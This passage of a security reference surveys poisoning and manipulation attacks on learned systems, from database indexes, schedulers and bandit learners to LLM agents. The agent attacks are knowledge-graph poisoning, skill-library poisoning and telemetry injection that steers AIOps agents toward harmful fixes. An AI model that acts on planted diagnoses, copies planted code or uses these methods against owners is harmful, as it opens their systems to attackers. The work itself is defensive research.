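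### Filtering, robust fitting and rebuilding an index

Filters and robust fitting methods usually look for points far from the rest. In the worked example, the worst-fitting key is 10, which is legitimate. Removing 11 and 12 would return the error to 0, but removing 10 and 11 would reduce it to 0.003, and with real, irregular data nobody could tell which pair to remove. Kornaropoulos and colleagues considered a filter called TRIM, which removes the points that cause the largest error, and expected it to discard many legitimate keys along with the poison. Sato and colleagues raise the same objection to standard robust regression, because the poison is right beside legitimate keys.

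Even a perfect filter would not be enough if it only kept the new keys out of the calculation. The records with keys 11 and 12 would still take up positions 2 and 3, so the original keys would be at positions 1, 4, 5 and 6. The best line through those four points has a mean squared error of 0.30, hardly better than before. The database would have to store the suspicious records somewhere else, which is one of the directions Sato and colleagues suggest in their work on the PGM-index. They reject adding dummy keys in advance wherever an attacker would put them, because the owner would then suffer the effects of an attack even if none happened.

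The upper limit on the damage may be more useful to a defender. For a single line, Sato and colleagues can calculate it in a few thousandths of a second. An operator who can tolerate a tenfold rise in error could use it to work out how many new keys the line can safely take, without judging which are malicious. The operator could then refit the line or switch to a B-tree before that many keys are added.

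Rolling back an index is of little use when the poison is in the records, because a rebuilt index will have the same bad fit unless someone deletes the poisoned records first. Rebuilding looks more promising after a run-time attack on ALEX, since ALEX handled poison well when it was there from the start. But Jue did not test this or any other defence, and the attacker could begin again as soon as the rebuild finished.

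### Components that learn from queries

An attacker who can only run queries on a database may still be able to poison a model it uses. Before running a query, the database estimates how many records will match. If the estimate is ten out of a million, the database will probably fetch the records one by one through an index, but if it is half a million, reading the whole table is faster. A learned cardinality estimator is a model that makes this estimate, often after training on past queries and their results. An attacker whose queries enter the training set may be able to distort the estimates so that the database chooses slow plans for other people's queries.

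A learned index advisor decides which indexes a database should have. Suppose a shop's customers search by product name, and an attacker sends thousands of searches by a field nobody else uses. An advisor that retrains on recent queries may build an index for that field. The new index takes up memory and has to be updated with every new record. If the owner limits the total size of the indexes, it may also displace the product-name index that customers need.

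Researchers turned to these components in 2024. *PACE* dealt with poisoning of cardinality estimators, and *Robustness of Updatable Learning-based Index Advisors against Poisoning Attack* dealt with poisoning of index advisors that keep learning. *TRAP* tested index advisors with small changes to their input. In 2025 *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* took what its subtitle calls a data-centric approach. Sato and colleagues, following work by Roei Schuster and others, trace the weaknesses of learned database components to two causes: fitting a model to past data gives that data a new way to influence the system, and tuning a component for the average case can make its worst case worse.

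Filtering is difficult here too, because each poisoned query can be valid and only the mix is unusual. The owner could limit how much any one account's queries count, but an attacker with many accounts would get around that. Rollback should work better than it does for an index, because the queries are only training material and the owner can discard them without losing records. A sensible precaution is to keep the previous model and a fixed set of trusted queries, and to reject any update that slows those queries down. This check protects only the kinds of query in the set, and going back to an old model also discards whatever the newer one had correctly learned about new demand. Anomaly detectors have the same problem, because an attacker may be able to shift their baseline gradually.

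### False facts in a knowledge graph

A language model can act on poisoned data that it looks up, even if it never learned from that data. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) attacked a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) that describes a large body of software. Its 42 million nodes represent functions, packages and other parts of the code, and its links record facts such as which function calls which. AI agents query it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data.

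In the main scenario, the attacker adds three nodes describing a function that receives users' requests, one that cleans the input and one that passes it to a database. The cleaning function does not exist in the real code. Before the change, an agent looking for protection against SQL injection (database commands hidden in a user's input) replied that it could not confirm any. Afterwards, it followed the false links and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

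This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. The false nodes contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions will not detect them. In another scenario, closer to infrastructure management, four false nodes led an agent to conclude that security events were being monitored when the events were going to the attacker.

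Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each model had 30 trials in the main test, and one trial failed for technical reasons.

| Test | Models | Trials in which the model accepted the false data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, competent forgery | 9 | 269 of 269 |
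| Yes-or-no question, forgery with some warning signs | 3 | 15 to 32% |
| Yes-or-no question, forgery with suspicious names | 3 | 0% |
| Open-ended request to analyse security, competent forgery | 3 | 3 to 55% |
| Plainly insecure code presented as standard practice | 3 | 0 to 20% |

The first row includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the raters originally classed as mixed because they accepted the claim with caveats. Without them, that model's rate was 80%. The form of the question mattered much more. With the open-ended request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in only 3.3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 6.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2%. An automated operator that works through a checklist before each software release is probably closer to the yes-or-no case.

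How the data arrived could also matter. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when the researchers pasted the data into its prompt as ordinary text, but always accepted it when a tool returned the same data. A test without the tool could therefore make an unsafe model look safe.

The attacker needs permission to write to the graph, which is hard to get in a well-run system. In the tested system, the tools shared a single database session without per-user permissions, so any authenticated user could change the graph. Giving agents read-only access prevented this, but it would not stop an attacker who had compromised the process that builds the graph from the source code.

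Other defences gave mixed results. Letting agents compare the graph with other sources reduced blind trust from 100% to between 0 and 25%, while stronger warnings in the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions to the model) had no effect. Asking a model to reconsider whether an attacker had planted a particular node exposed the forgery in at least 96.7% of trials with real tools, but this requires someone to suspect the right node first. When the challenge did not name a node, models flagged genuine data as often as false data.

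Comparing the graph with an earlier copy helps agents catch only some false changes. Agents treated a node as suspicious when they could see that it was new. But when the attacker edited a real function's description to say that it was safe and that the security team had reviewed it, three models still accepted the claim in 96.6 to 100% of trials, even though they could see both versions. Descriptions of code change often, so the edit looked like an ordinary update. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose checking whether the code itself contains a matching change, but they have not tested this. Rebuilding the graph from trusted source code should remove the false facts, though any unsafe release that an agent had already approved would remain in service.

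### Agents that copy planted skills

Some coding agents save the programs they write, called skills, in a library and consult them for similar tasks. These libraries may also accept skills from the public. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 98,380 skills in online marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones. In the EVOMAL attack, an agent only has to read a malicious skill, because it may then copy the harmful code into a new skill, which it saves and runs. Earlier attacks relied on the agent running the malicious skill itself.

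The attack wraps the harmful code in what looks like required boilerplate, so an agent using the skill as a template tends to keep it. Wu and colleagues added eight such skills to a library of 232 harmless ones. For each task, the agent received the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task and had to write a reusable tool. The researchers tested six models on 153 tasks from real software issues and counted how often the agent saved a new malicious skill.

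The models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Devstral-Small-2, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. The rate ranged from 20.3% for GPT-OSS and MiniMax to 41.8% for DeepSeek, and nearly all the copied code ran. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted. Without the boilerplate, DeepSeek still copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks.

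The research setup behind these rates favours copying, because the agent had to write a tool for every task and Wu and colleagues had selected tasks that involved software tools. On the full set of 500 tasks, DeepSeek's rate fell to 25.8%. An attacker can raise the rate by rewriting the planted skills' descriptions to suit one kind of task. The highest result was 86.7%, for Qwen3 on only 15 tasks about test fixtures. A control version without the boilerplate or the harmful code scored 46.7% on the same tasks, so the measure evidently also counts some harmless resemblance.

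EVOMAL also shows why deleting the original poison may not be enough. Wu and colleagues ran the agents for five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library with skills from the latest round. They removed the planted skills after the first round. Even so, Qwen3's rate rose to 68% and Gemma's to 29.4%. Devstral's held steady, GPT-OSS's declined slowly, and DeepSeek's and MiniMax's fell back at once. DeepSeek had copied the most in the first test, but its new skills were too specialised to come up again in later tasks. Qwen3 and Gemma wrote more general skills, which kept reappearing as templates.

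Existing filters did poorly. A blocklist of names missed every planted skill, and a code scanner's detection rate dropped to 25% after the attacker rewrote one line. A prompt-injection classifier caught the malicious skills but also flagged 47% of the harmless ones. A system prompt instruction discouraging this kind of copying worked much better, reducing the rate to 6.7% or less without a significant loss in completed tasks. Prompt warnings failed against false facts in a knowledge graph, probably because an agent can recognise boilerplate it has been told not to copy but has no such way to spot a well-made false fact.

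Wu and colleagues regard the instruction as a soft control whose effect depends on the model, and pair it with a gate that quarantines new skills unless they carry an approved signature. Rollback can also work, but only if the owner restores a version of the library that predates the first planted skill. The owner then loses every useful skill the agent has written since, unless someone checks those skills one by one.

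## False demand and false feedback: steering an optimiser

An attacker can redirect resources by creating some of the demand that an optimiser serves, or by supplying some of the reports about what worked, even while the optimiser follows its own rules exactly. When the misleading input is live traffic, the owner has no earlier copy to restore, as they would with a skill library.

### A scheduler and four queues

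Suppose a scheduler shares two transmitters among four areas, called cells. In each round it serves the two cells with the most data waiting. The queues hold 60, 50, 45 and 20 units, so it serves the first and second cells. If an attacker requests 6 more units in the third cell, that queue rises to 51. The scheduler then serves the first and third cells, and the second gets nothing.

The attacker has added 3.4% to total demand and sent nothing to the second cell, so an operator who looks there for a flood of traffic will find only ordinary customers waiting. This small addition does disproportionate damage because the rule gives all service to the longer queue, so a queue of 50 gets full service if the other queue is 45 but none if the other is 51.

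The amount of false demand the attacker needs depends on the gaps between queues. To shut out the first cell, the attacker has to lift both the second and the third above 60, which takes 27 units. The amount also rises if the attack continues. Suppose that each served cell empties its queue and every cell then receives as much new data as it did before. The second cell now has 100 units waiting, and the attacker needs 97 units to lift the first and third above it. The victim's growing queue therefore gives it some protection, unless the waiting data expire first.

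### Satellite beams

Communication satellites in low orbit can face the same choice. A satellite has too little power and bandwidth to cover its whole area at once, so it points its beams at a few cells at a time and keeps switching between cells, which is called beam hopping. *JANUS* (Aviv, Idan and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack on this scheduling in a constellation of 1,584 satellites modelled on part of Starlink. Each satellite covered 19 cells, had five beams and chose new cells every 20 milliseconds. Data still waiting after 15 decisions, or 0.3 seconds, expired.

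The attacker controls a botnet of customers' terminals, each able to send 25 megabits per second (Mbps), and uses them to send ordinary traffic to cells that compete with the victim's. The attacker has no access to the satellites or the scheduler, but can work out from public orbital data which satellite serves the victim, and can estimate demand by listening to transmissions.

The attack kept the victim's cell without a beam in 98.7% of single decisions against a scheduler that ranked cells only by waiting data. About 26% of the victims would have gone unserved anyway, since only five of the 19 cells get a beam. Among the rest, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time. Half of the successful attacks needed no more than 0.44 gigabits per second (Gbps), or about 18 terminals. The largest tenth needed at least 65.9 Gbps, or more than 2,600 terminals, and Aviv and colleagues note that the network's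 own links might not carry that much traffic.

When the attack lasted for 15 decisions in a row, 94.8% of victims got no service in any of them. The bandwidth the attacker needed rose as it does in the four-cell example, from a median of under 1 Gbps at the start to about 7.5 Gbps at the end, or roughly 300 terminals. Fifteen decisions take only 0.3 seconds, but with one decision per second, the attack still excluded the victim from 95.9% of decisions over 15 seconds, about as long as a Starlink terminal stays assigned to one satellite.

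One variant included a rule against lighting neighbouring cells at the same time, to prevent interference. The attacker could then make the victim's cell ineligible by raising demand in a neighbouring cell, which reduced the median traffic needed at the end to about 1.4 Gbps.

Aviv and colleagues also attacked schedulers trained by reinforcement learning. These schedulers learn by trial and error to earn a high score, in this case for delivering data with little delay. They have no visible threshold to overtake, so the attacker tests traffic patterns on a model of the scheduler until one works. The attack excluded the victim from 67.4% of single decisions with 0.2 Gbps and from 92.1% with 5 Gbps. Over 15 decisions, victims lost between 78% and 81% of the data they would otherwise have received.

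Keeping the trained model secret helped very little. Using outside estimates of traffic, an attacker who planned the attack using the real scheduler excluded the victim from 61.6% of decisions. The figure was 59.2% when the attacker planned with separately trained substitutes.

### What the beam defences cost

Aviv and colleagues tested several changes to the schedulers against attacks lasting 15 decisions. Each percentage below is the share of decisions that excluded the victim.

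| Defence | Ranking scheduler | Learned scheduler | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 91.9% | – |
| Two of five beams go to the cells that have waited longest | 23.5% | 49.6% | 40% of the beams no longer follow demand |
| One beam goes to the cell that has waited longest | 40.8% | 65.7% | 20% of the beams no longer follow demand |
| One beam goes to a random unserved cell | 43.8% | 75.5% | The same 20%, and the beam may go to a nearly empty queue |
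| No cell gets more than three turns in a row | 56.0% | 88.7% | A cell that really is the busiest loses its beam |
| The scheduler averages new demand with old | 72.0% | 79.4% | The scheduler responds late to a real surge |

Reservation works best because it gives the victim some service regardless of the other queues. In the four-cell example, reserving one of the two transmitters for the longest-waiting cell would give the second cell a turn in roughly one round out of three. Without an attack, though, the same rule gives the fourth cell, which has 20 units, turns that the second cell could have used better.

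Averaging has a more predictable drawback, which is that it delays the scheduler's response to any surge. The tested version gives equal weight to the new reading and the previous average, so the scheduler registers half of a sudden surge in the first round, three-quarters in the second and seven-eighths in the third. The delay is the same for genuine demand, such as a crowd arriving at a stadium. Averaging also does little against an attacker who starts a few rounds early.

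Aviv and colleagues did not measure how much the defences worsen customer service in normal conditions, so nobody can yet say whether the best defence is worth two beams in five. They also tested the defences only against attacks that were not designed to get around them, and expect that an attacker who did plan for a defence could regain some of the effect by spending more.

### Faking a broken link

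Unlike a beam scheduler, which responds to the amount of traffic, Blink, a research system for routing around failures, responds to how the traffic behaves. Computers that use TCP, the internet's usual protocol for reliable delivery, resend a packet if no acknowledgement arrives. When a link breaks, many connections start doing this at once. Blink runs inside a router and monitors 64 connections, or flows, to each block of destination addresses. If half of them are resending packets, it treats the path as failed and switches to another.

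Faking a repeated packet is easy, so the attacker's main task is to get enough flows into the sample. Blink uses a fixed calculation to assign each flow to one of 64 slots, and it monitors one flow per slot. When that flow ends or sends nothing for two seconds, another takes its place. In the traffic that Meier and colleagues used, a genuine flow kept its slot for 8.37 seconds on average. The attacker's flows never stop, so each one that gets a slot keeps it until Blink clears the whole sample, which it does every 8.5 minutes. The attacker doesn't have to open a real connection to the destination.

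Let $q$ be the malicious share of the traffic and $t_R$ the average time that a genuine flow stays in its slot. After $t$ seconds, a slot has had about $t/t_R$ chances to fall to the attacker, so the probability that a malicious flow holds it is

$$p = 1 - (1-q)^{t/t_R}$$

With $q$ at 5.25%, the expected number of malicious flows in the sample, $64p$, reaches the necessary 32 when

$$t = t_R \times \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-q)} = 8.37 \times \frac{0.693}{0.0539} \approx 108 \text{ seconds}$$

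Meier and colleagues, however, give an average of 172 seconds, at which point their formula predicts about 43 malicious flows. In their simulations, malicious flows filled half of the sample after about 200 seconds. They say the experiments match the theory, but they do not explain the difference.

The slots may account for some of the gap between the estimate and the experiment. The formula treats every slot as equally open to the attacker, but each flow can enter only the slot assigned to it. Spreading the experiment's 105 malicious flows at random over 64 slots leaves about 12 slots with none, where Blink will never watch a malicious flow. The 105 flows were also 5.0% of the 2,105 total, rather than 5.25%. Allowing for both moves the estimate to about 147 seconds, which still leaves a gap. Each of these times is well within the 510 seconds the attacker has before Blink clears its sample.

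Five per cent of the traffic to a popular destination is a lot, but Meier and colleagues think a small botnet could generate it. The attacker may gain a great deal, because the new path could be one they control. The researchers suggest having Blink check the timing of the repeated packets. How long a computer waits before resending a packet depends on the usual round-trip time, so a real failure produces a characteristic spread of delays. An attacker would need to know the round-trip times of the genuine flows to imitate that spread.

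### Bursts and silence

A satellite has a fixed number of beams, so false demand in one cell takes service from another. With an autoscaler, which can buy more capacity, false demand mainly raises the owner's bill, as *DDoS Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2015) describes. The attacker can also keep the request rate low to avoid notice, according to *Cyber-Storms Come from Clouds* (2019). Switching autoscaling off would not solve the problem, because the same requests would then overload the service.

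In 2017 the computer scientist Anat Bremler-Barr and colleagues demonstrated on Amazon's cloud that an attacker can cause both kinds of damage at once. Their "Yo-Yo" attack alternates bursts of requests with silence so that the autoscaler keeps adding and removing machines.

The ticket shop from the start of this reference illustrates the timing. It normally runs ten copies of its program, with a maximum of 40, and its autoscaler waits five minutes before removing any. Suppose new copies take two minutes to start and the attacker can add three times the customers' load. During those two minutes, ten copies have to do the work of 40, and the shop slows or fails. As soon as the new copies are ready, the attacker stops, and the shop pays for 30 idle copies for five minutes. When the autoscaler removes them, the attacker begins again.

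| Over one hour | Steady attack | Yo-Yo attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time the attacker spends sending | 60 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Time the shop is overloaded | 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Copies the owner pays for | 40 | 40 |

A shorter wait before the autoscaler removes spare copies reduces the owner's bill but brings the next overload sooner. If the autoscaler kept spare copies for 30 minutes, the shop would be overloaded for only two minutes in every 32, but the attacker could keep the bill at four times its normal level by sending traffic for one-sixteenth of the time.

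Faster start-up helps only up to a point. Ronen Ben David and Bremler-Barr tested Kubernetes on Google's cloud in 2021. Kubernetes can start a copy quickly on a machine that is already running, but it has to wait for new machines when the existing ones are full, and the attack still worked. They also trained models that could recognise the attack's pattern. Such a model would need to tell an attacker's bursts from genuine ones and from equipment trouble, since autoscalers can also go wrong without an attacker. *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines how faults in cloud infrastructure lead autoscalers to misallocate resources.

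### Cars that are not there

Some newer traffic signals allocate green time using messages from vehicles. In 2018 Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues analysed one such system, I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. Equipped cars broadcast their position and speed, and the controller plans the signals to minimise total delay at the junction. The attacker in this analysis controls one car's radio and sends false positions and speeds under that car's valid credentials, so signature checks do not detect the false data.

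When few cars have the equipment, I-SIG estimates how many unequipped cars are waiting. It finds the farthest equipped car that has stopped and treats the lane between that car and the junction as full of unequipped cars. An attacker who reports a stopped car at the far end of an empty lane therefore adds an imaginary queue, and the controller gives that lane green time that real queues need.

In simulation, false messages from a single car raised total delay by up to 68.1%. I-SIG normally cuts delay by 26.6%, so at that maximum, delay was 23.4% higher than with no such system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234). The backed-up cars also blocked other lanes, and in one case 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that should have taken half a minute. A camera or a detector in the road could show that the lane is empty, because the attacker's radio affects neither.

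Later work extended this to traffic signals that use reinforcement learning. Ao Qu, Yihong Tang and Wei Ma showed in simulation that a group of vehicles could coordinate false reports to shorten their own journeys. The benefit shrank as the group grew, presumably because more cheating vehicles were competing for limited green time. Selfish drivers may be a more common threat than saboteurs, since they gain from every successful false report.

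### False reports of success and failure

An attacker can also steer an optimiser through its feedback. Pytheas, a research system for improving video streaming, groups viewers by features such as location and internet provider. It tries different settings, collects quality reports from viewers' devices and applies whatever scores best to the whole group. This speeds up learning, but it also gives each viewer some influence over the service the rest of the group receives.

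Suppose Pytheas is choosing between two server sites for a group of viewers. Honest viewers would score site A at 80 and site B at 70. If one report in ten falsely scores A at 0 and B at 100, the averages become 72 and 73, and Pytheas moves the whole group to the worse site. If an attacker does this in many groups, site B may become overloaded, and then even the honest scores will fall.

Meier and colleagues point out that an attacker on a network link can do this without any false reports, by slowing the traffic to one site. They suggest that Pytheas look at the spread of results within a group and treat the few slow viewers separately. In the example, the medians would still be 80 and 70, so a rule based on medians would choose correctly, but it might be slow to help a minority of viewers with a real problem.

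PCC is a research protocol for congestion control, which means deciding how fast a computer should send data without overloading the network. It tries a slightly higher rate and a slightly lower one, scores each by the data delivered and lost, and moves towards the better one. An attacker on the link can falsify this feedback by dropping just enough packets during the better trial to make the scores equal. PCC then repeats the trials with larger differences, up to 5%, and never settles on a rate. If a thousand such flows of 100 Mbps each moved in step, the load at their destination would swing between 95 and 105 Gbps.

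PCC could check for losses that always coincide with one kind of trial, or limit itself to smaller changes in rate. Smaller changes would reduce the swings, but on a noisy line they would also make it harder for PCC to identify the better rate. Meier and colleagues ran experiments only on Blink. They derived the attacks on Pytheas and PCC from the two designs, so how well these attacks would work in practice is uncertain.

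### The price of misleading a learner

Both Pytheas and PCC must balance using the option that looks best against trying others that might be better. Mathematicians call this the "multi-armed bandit" problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) studied how much an attacker must alter the feedback such a learner receives to make it choose a bad option almost every time.

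The attacker sees which action the learner takes and can change the reward before the learner receives it. To keep the total size of the changes small, the attacker lowers the rewards of every action except the target. The learner soon estimates that these actions give low rewards and rarely tries them again, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. Raising the target action's rewards instead would require a change in almost every round.

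One common learner, called ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$ and otherwise picks the action with the best average so far. If $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the expected number of random choices in $T$ rounds is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T} \approx \ln T + 0.58$$

This comes to about 10 in 10,000 rounds and only about 14 in a million. The attacker has to act only when a random choice lands on an action other than the target. If $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which action $i$ is really better than the target, $K$ the number of actions and $\sigma$ the noise in the rewards, the total cost grows roughly as

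$$\left(\sum_i \Delta_i\right)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$$

Jun and colleagues simulated an attack on a learner choosing between two actions whose average rewards differed by 0.1. The learner took the worse action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with six rounds without the attack. They also attacked UCB, a learner that gives a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. It took the worse action in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. In both cases, the attacker did not need to know the true average rewards.

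These results assume that the attacker can alter every reward by any amount, which few attackers could do. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only add false reports, each within the permitted range, as a fake customer might. Suppose a learner has 100 reports on route A, averaging 80 out of 100, and the attacker prefers route B, which averages 60. Adding about 46 false reports of zero would lower A's average to 55. The extra reports also reduce UCB's uncertainty about A, so it waits longer before trying that route again.

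Zeng and colleagues proved that the share of rounds in which the attacker must send a false report still becomes negligible over time. Their proof requires the lowest permitted score to be well below the target's average, so that the attacker can make the alternatives look worse than the target. They cite later work in which an attack succeeds even when the target's average equals the lowest permitted score.

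Some bandit algorithms do not assume that rewards follow a stable pattern, and can cope with rewards that an opponent has chosen. Their performance guarantees apply only to the rewards they receive, so they do not protect an owner who cares about the rewards before tampering. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) studies reward tampering against these algorithms and finds that the attacker's difficulty depends on which action the attacker wants to promote. An action that already does well is easy to promote, but for one that always does worst, the attacker has to improve its apparent results substantially.

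Other researchers have designed bandit algorithms to resist corrupted rewards, but their proofs usually assume that the attacker must choose the corruption before seeing the learner's action, as both Jun and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues point out. An attacker on the link between a manager and its measurements could choose the corruption after seeing the action.

Continued exploration would force an attacker to falsify more feedback to steer ε-greedy. If the learner kept choosing at random in 1% of rounds, it would do so about 100 times in 10,000 rounds instead of ten, and the total falsification needed would grow in proportion to time. An infrastructure manager may need to explore anyway, because conditions change. But 1% of its decisions would then be random, and the attacker would still control nearly all the rest.

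### Learned controllers and fixed rules

A learned optimiser may stop learning after deployment. An attacker can then influence it only through its current inputs, as with a fixed rule. The evidence does not show that such optimisers are generally easier to steer than fixed rules.

Zhi Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, compared learned and conventional congestion controllers on real implementations running over an emulated network. They trained an adversary to vary the available bandwidth so that a controller wasted as much of it as possible, with limits on how abruptly the bandwidth could change. They compared each controller's worst result with its performance under random changes within the same limits.

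| Controller | Type | Bandwidth used under random changes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7% | 82.7% |
| Orca | Learned | 95.6% | 83.5% |
| TCP Vegas | Conventional | 65.2% | 48.4% |
| TCP Illinois | Conventional | 98.7% | 80.3% |
| Cubic | Conventional | 94.5% | 75.7% |
| TCP LP | Conventional | 85.6% | 56.0% |

The learned controllers lost 7 and 12 percentage points, while the conventional ones lost between 17 and 30. Zhi Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers made much larger changes than the others and matched them better to the available bandwidth, although they had suspected that learned controllers might adjust more smoothly. TCP LP did worst, partly because it is designed to give way to other traffic. It treats rising delay as a sign of congestion and cuts its rate sharply, so the adversary could trigger these cuts by letting delay build up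 over several cycles.

The comparison covers only wasted bandwidth, which was the harm the adversary aimed to cause. Queueing delay also rose under attack, from 12.7 to 61.5 milliseconds on the bandwidth pattern made for Orca. Zhi Chen and colleagues do not assume that a real attacker could control bandwidth this precisely, so the figures measure resistance to difficult conditions more than the damage an attack would do.

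Retraining Orca on some of the difficult patterns raised its bandwidth use from 85.5% to 91.7% on the pattern made to defeat it. On the ordinary synthetic tests, it used slightly more bandwidth than before, but its average queueing delay rose from 14.2 to 21.0 milliseconds. An attacker could also train a new adversary against the retrained version.

JANUS gives a more mixed comparison. The attack defeated the ranking scheduler more often than the learned one when it could use as much traffic as it needed, but less often when traffic was limited. An attacker with 0.2 Gbps could exclude 67% of victims from the learned scheduler's choices. Half of the successful attacks on the ranking scheduler needed 0.44 Gbps or more, so even 0.44 Gbps would have excluded no more than about 62% of victims from its choices. The learned scheduler also recovered more slowly and benefited less from every tested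 defence. About 12% of its runs were still degraded 15 decisions after the attack, compared with 1.2% for the ranking scheduler.

Learning from live feedback makes an optimiser easier to steer, because the attacker can change how it will act later as well as what it does now. The autoscaler goes back to ten copies soon after the false requests stop, but a bandit learner may keep avoiding a good action long after the tampering stops, because it seldom tries the action again and so gets little evidence that the action is good.

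The same applies to learned systems that defend networks. In 2018 Yi Han and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents to protect a critical server in a simulated network by isolating machines as an intruder spread. When they reversed some rewards during training, or misreported which machines the intruder had taken, an agent could learn to make poor choices. In later work they showed that an attacker could do this with no access to the agent's model and only a partial view of the network. They also proposed applying the opposite of the attacker's likely changes to the agent's input, which reduced the damage with little effect on normal training.

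An operator choosing between the two kinds of optimiser should also consider how easy it is to work out what an attack requires. Under the four-cell rule, anyone can calculate that shutting out the second cell takes 6 units, and the operator can decide whether that is too few. For a learned scheduler, the operator has to find the amount by experiment, and the results with substitute models suggest that an attacker can run much the same experiments.

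## Misleading text in logs and alerts

To steer an optimiser, an attacker must distort its numerical inputs, such as demand or delay. An automated operator also reads text, and outsiders can put text into its logs by sending requests that fail. If that text contains a convincing but false explanation of the failure, the operator may carry out the recommended repair.

### From alert to remedy

An automated operator usually handles an incident in three stages, according to Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. ("AIOps" is the industry's name for using AI to run computer systems.)

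1. An alert or a ticket starts the operator. A monitoring rule might raise an alert when too many requests fail within a minute, for example. Some operators run on a schedule instead.
2. The operator investigates by querying telemetry, including traces, which record the path of a request from one service to the next. It can also run commands on the machines. The language model reads each result and decides what to check next.
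3. The operator reports a cause and a remedy. A person reviews and applies the remedy, or software applies it at once.

This design is appealing because nobody has to write a rule for each possible fault, but the diagnosis depends on whatever text the model read during the second stage.

Logs include some text from outsiders because engineers need it to find faults. When a visitor asks the ticket shop for a page that does not exist, the server logs the requested address and may also log the page the visitor came from and the name of the browser. If hundreds of visitors have followed a mistyped link in a newsletter, these details will reveal it. But the visitor's software supplies all of them, so an attacker can replace them with any text.

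### Creating an incident and explaining it

In telemetry injection, an attacker uses ordinary requests to make a system write text of the attacker's choosing into its own telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues consider an outsider who has no password and does not know which language model the automated operator uses, what the system logs or whether a person reviews the operator's decisions. Earlier researchers who studied attacks using false telemetry against learned network defences assumed that the attacker had already broken in.

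The attacker first checks what software the public site runs and chooses a change that would weaken the site. They then write a false diagnosis that makes the change seem like a sensible fix, and send many failing requests containing it. Because the attacker cannot see the logs, they put the text in every field that the server might record.

The failures also trigger the alert that starts the operator, so the attacker creates both the incident and its explanation, and can make the two match. An operator investigating a surge of missing pages finds log entries that seem to explain it. If the operator adopts the remedy, the attacker can exploit the weakness.

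Security engineers have long known of log injection, in which an attacker uses line breaks or other special characters to forge or cut off log entries. Telemetry injection leaves the log's format intact, so strict formatting does not prevent it. Each entry accurately records a request that failed, just as the processor readings were accurate when false demand misled the autoscaler.

### The attack on three applications

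Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack with AIOpsLab, a benchmark for automated operators, using its three applications: a social network (SocialNet), an online shop (AstronomyShop) and a booking service (HotelReservation). They tested two agent designs, each running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can take past failures into account.

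The attacker wanted one of three harmful remedies:

- adding the attacker's software source to the system, which would let the attacker install any code;
- replacing a service with an older version that has known security holes;
- weakening a security setting, for example by removing encryption from the checks that services make on each other.

This makes 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times, for 180 trials. More than 100 failed requests within a minute set off the alert, and the agent could take up to 35 actions. An attack succeeded if the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's. Another language model, o4-mini, judged whether the two matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

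The counts below come from the run-by-run results in the extended version of the paper (2025).

| Trials | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 162 of 180 | 90% |
| SocialNet | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| ReAct | 82 of 90 | 91% |
| Flash | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 | 84% |
| Older version | 56 of 60 | 93% |
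| Attacker's software source | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| Weaker security setting | 53 of 60 | 88% |

The conference paper also reports 90%, but its breakdown lists 20 failures instead of 18: two on SocialNet, five on AstronomyShop and 13 on HotelReservation. That would make the rate 89%. RSAC, the company where several of the researchers work, gives 89.2%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

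Results differed widely between applications because the application determined what reached the agent. In HotelReservation, the attacker could plant text only in web addresses, which replace spaces and punctuation with codes, so the false diagnosis arrived garbled. AstronomyShop produced much telemetry that the attacker could not alter, and in four of the attack's five failures there, the false text never reached the agent. The attack still did better on AstronomyShop, even though it produced fewer than six tainted records per hundred requests there, compared with about 22 on HotelReservation, so readability seems to matter more than volume.

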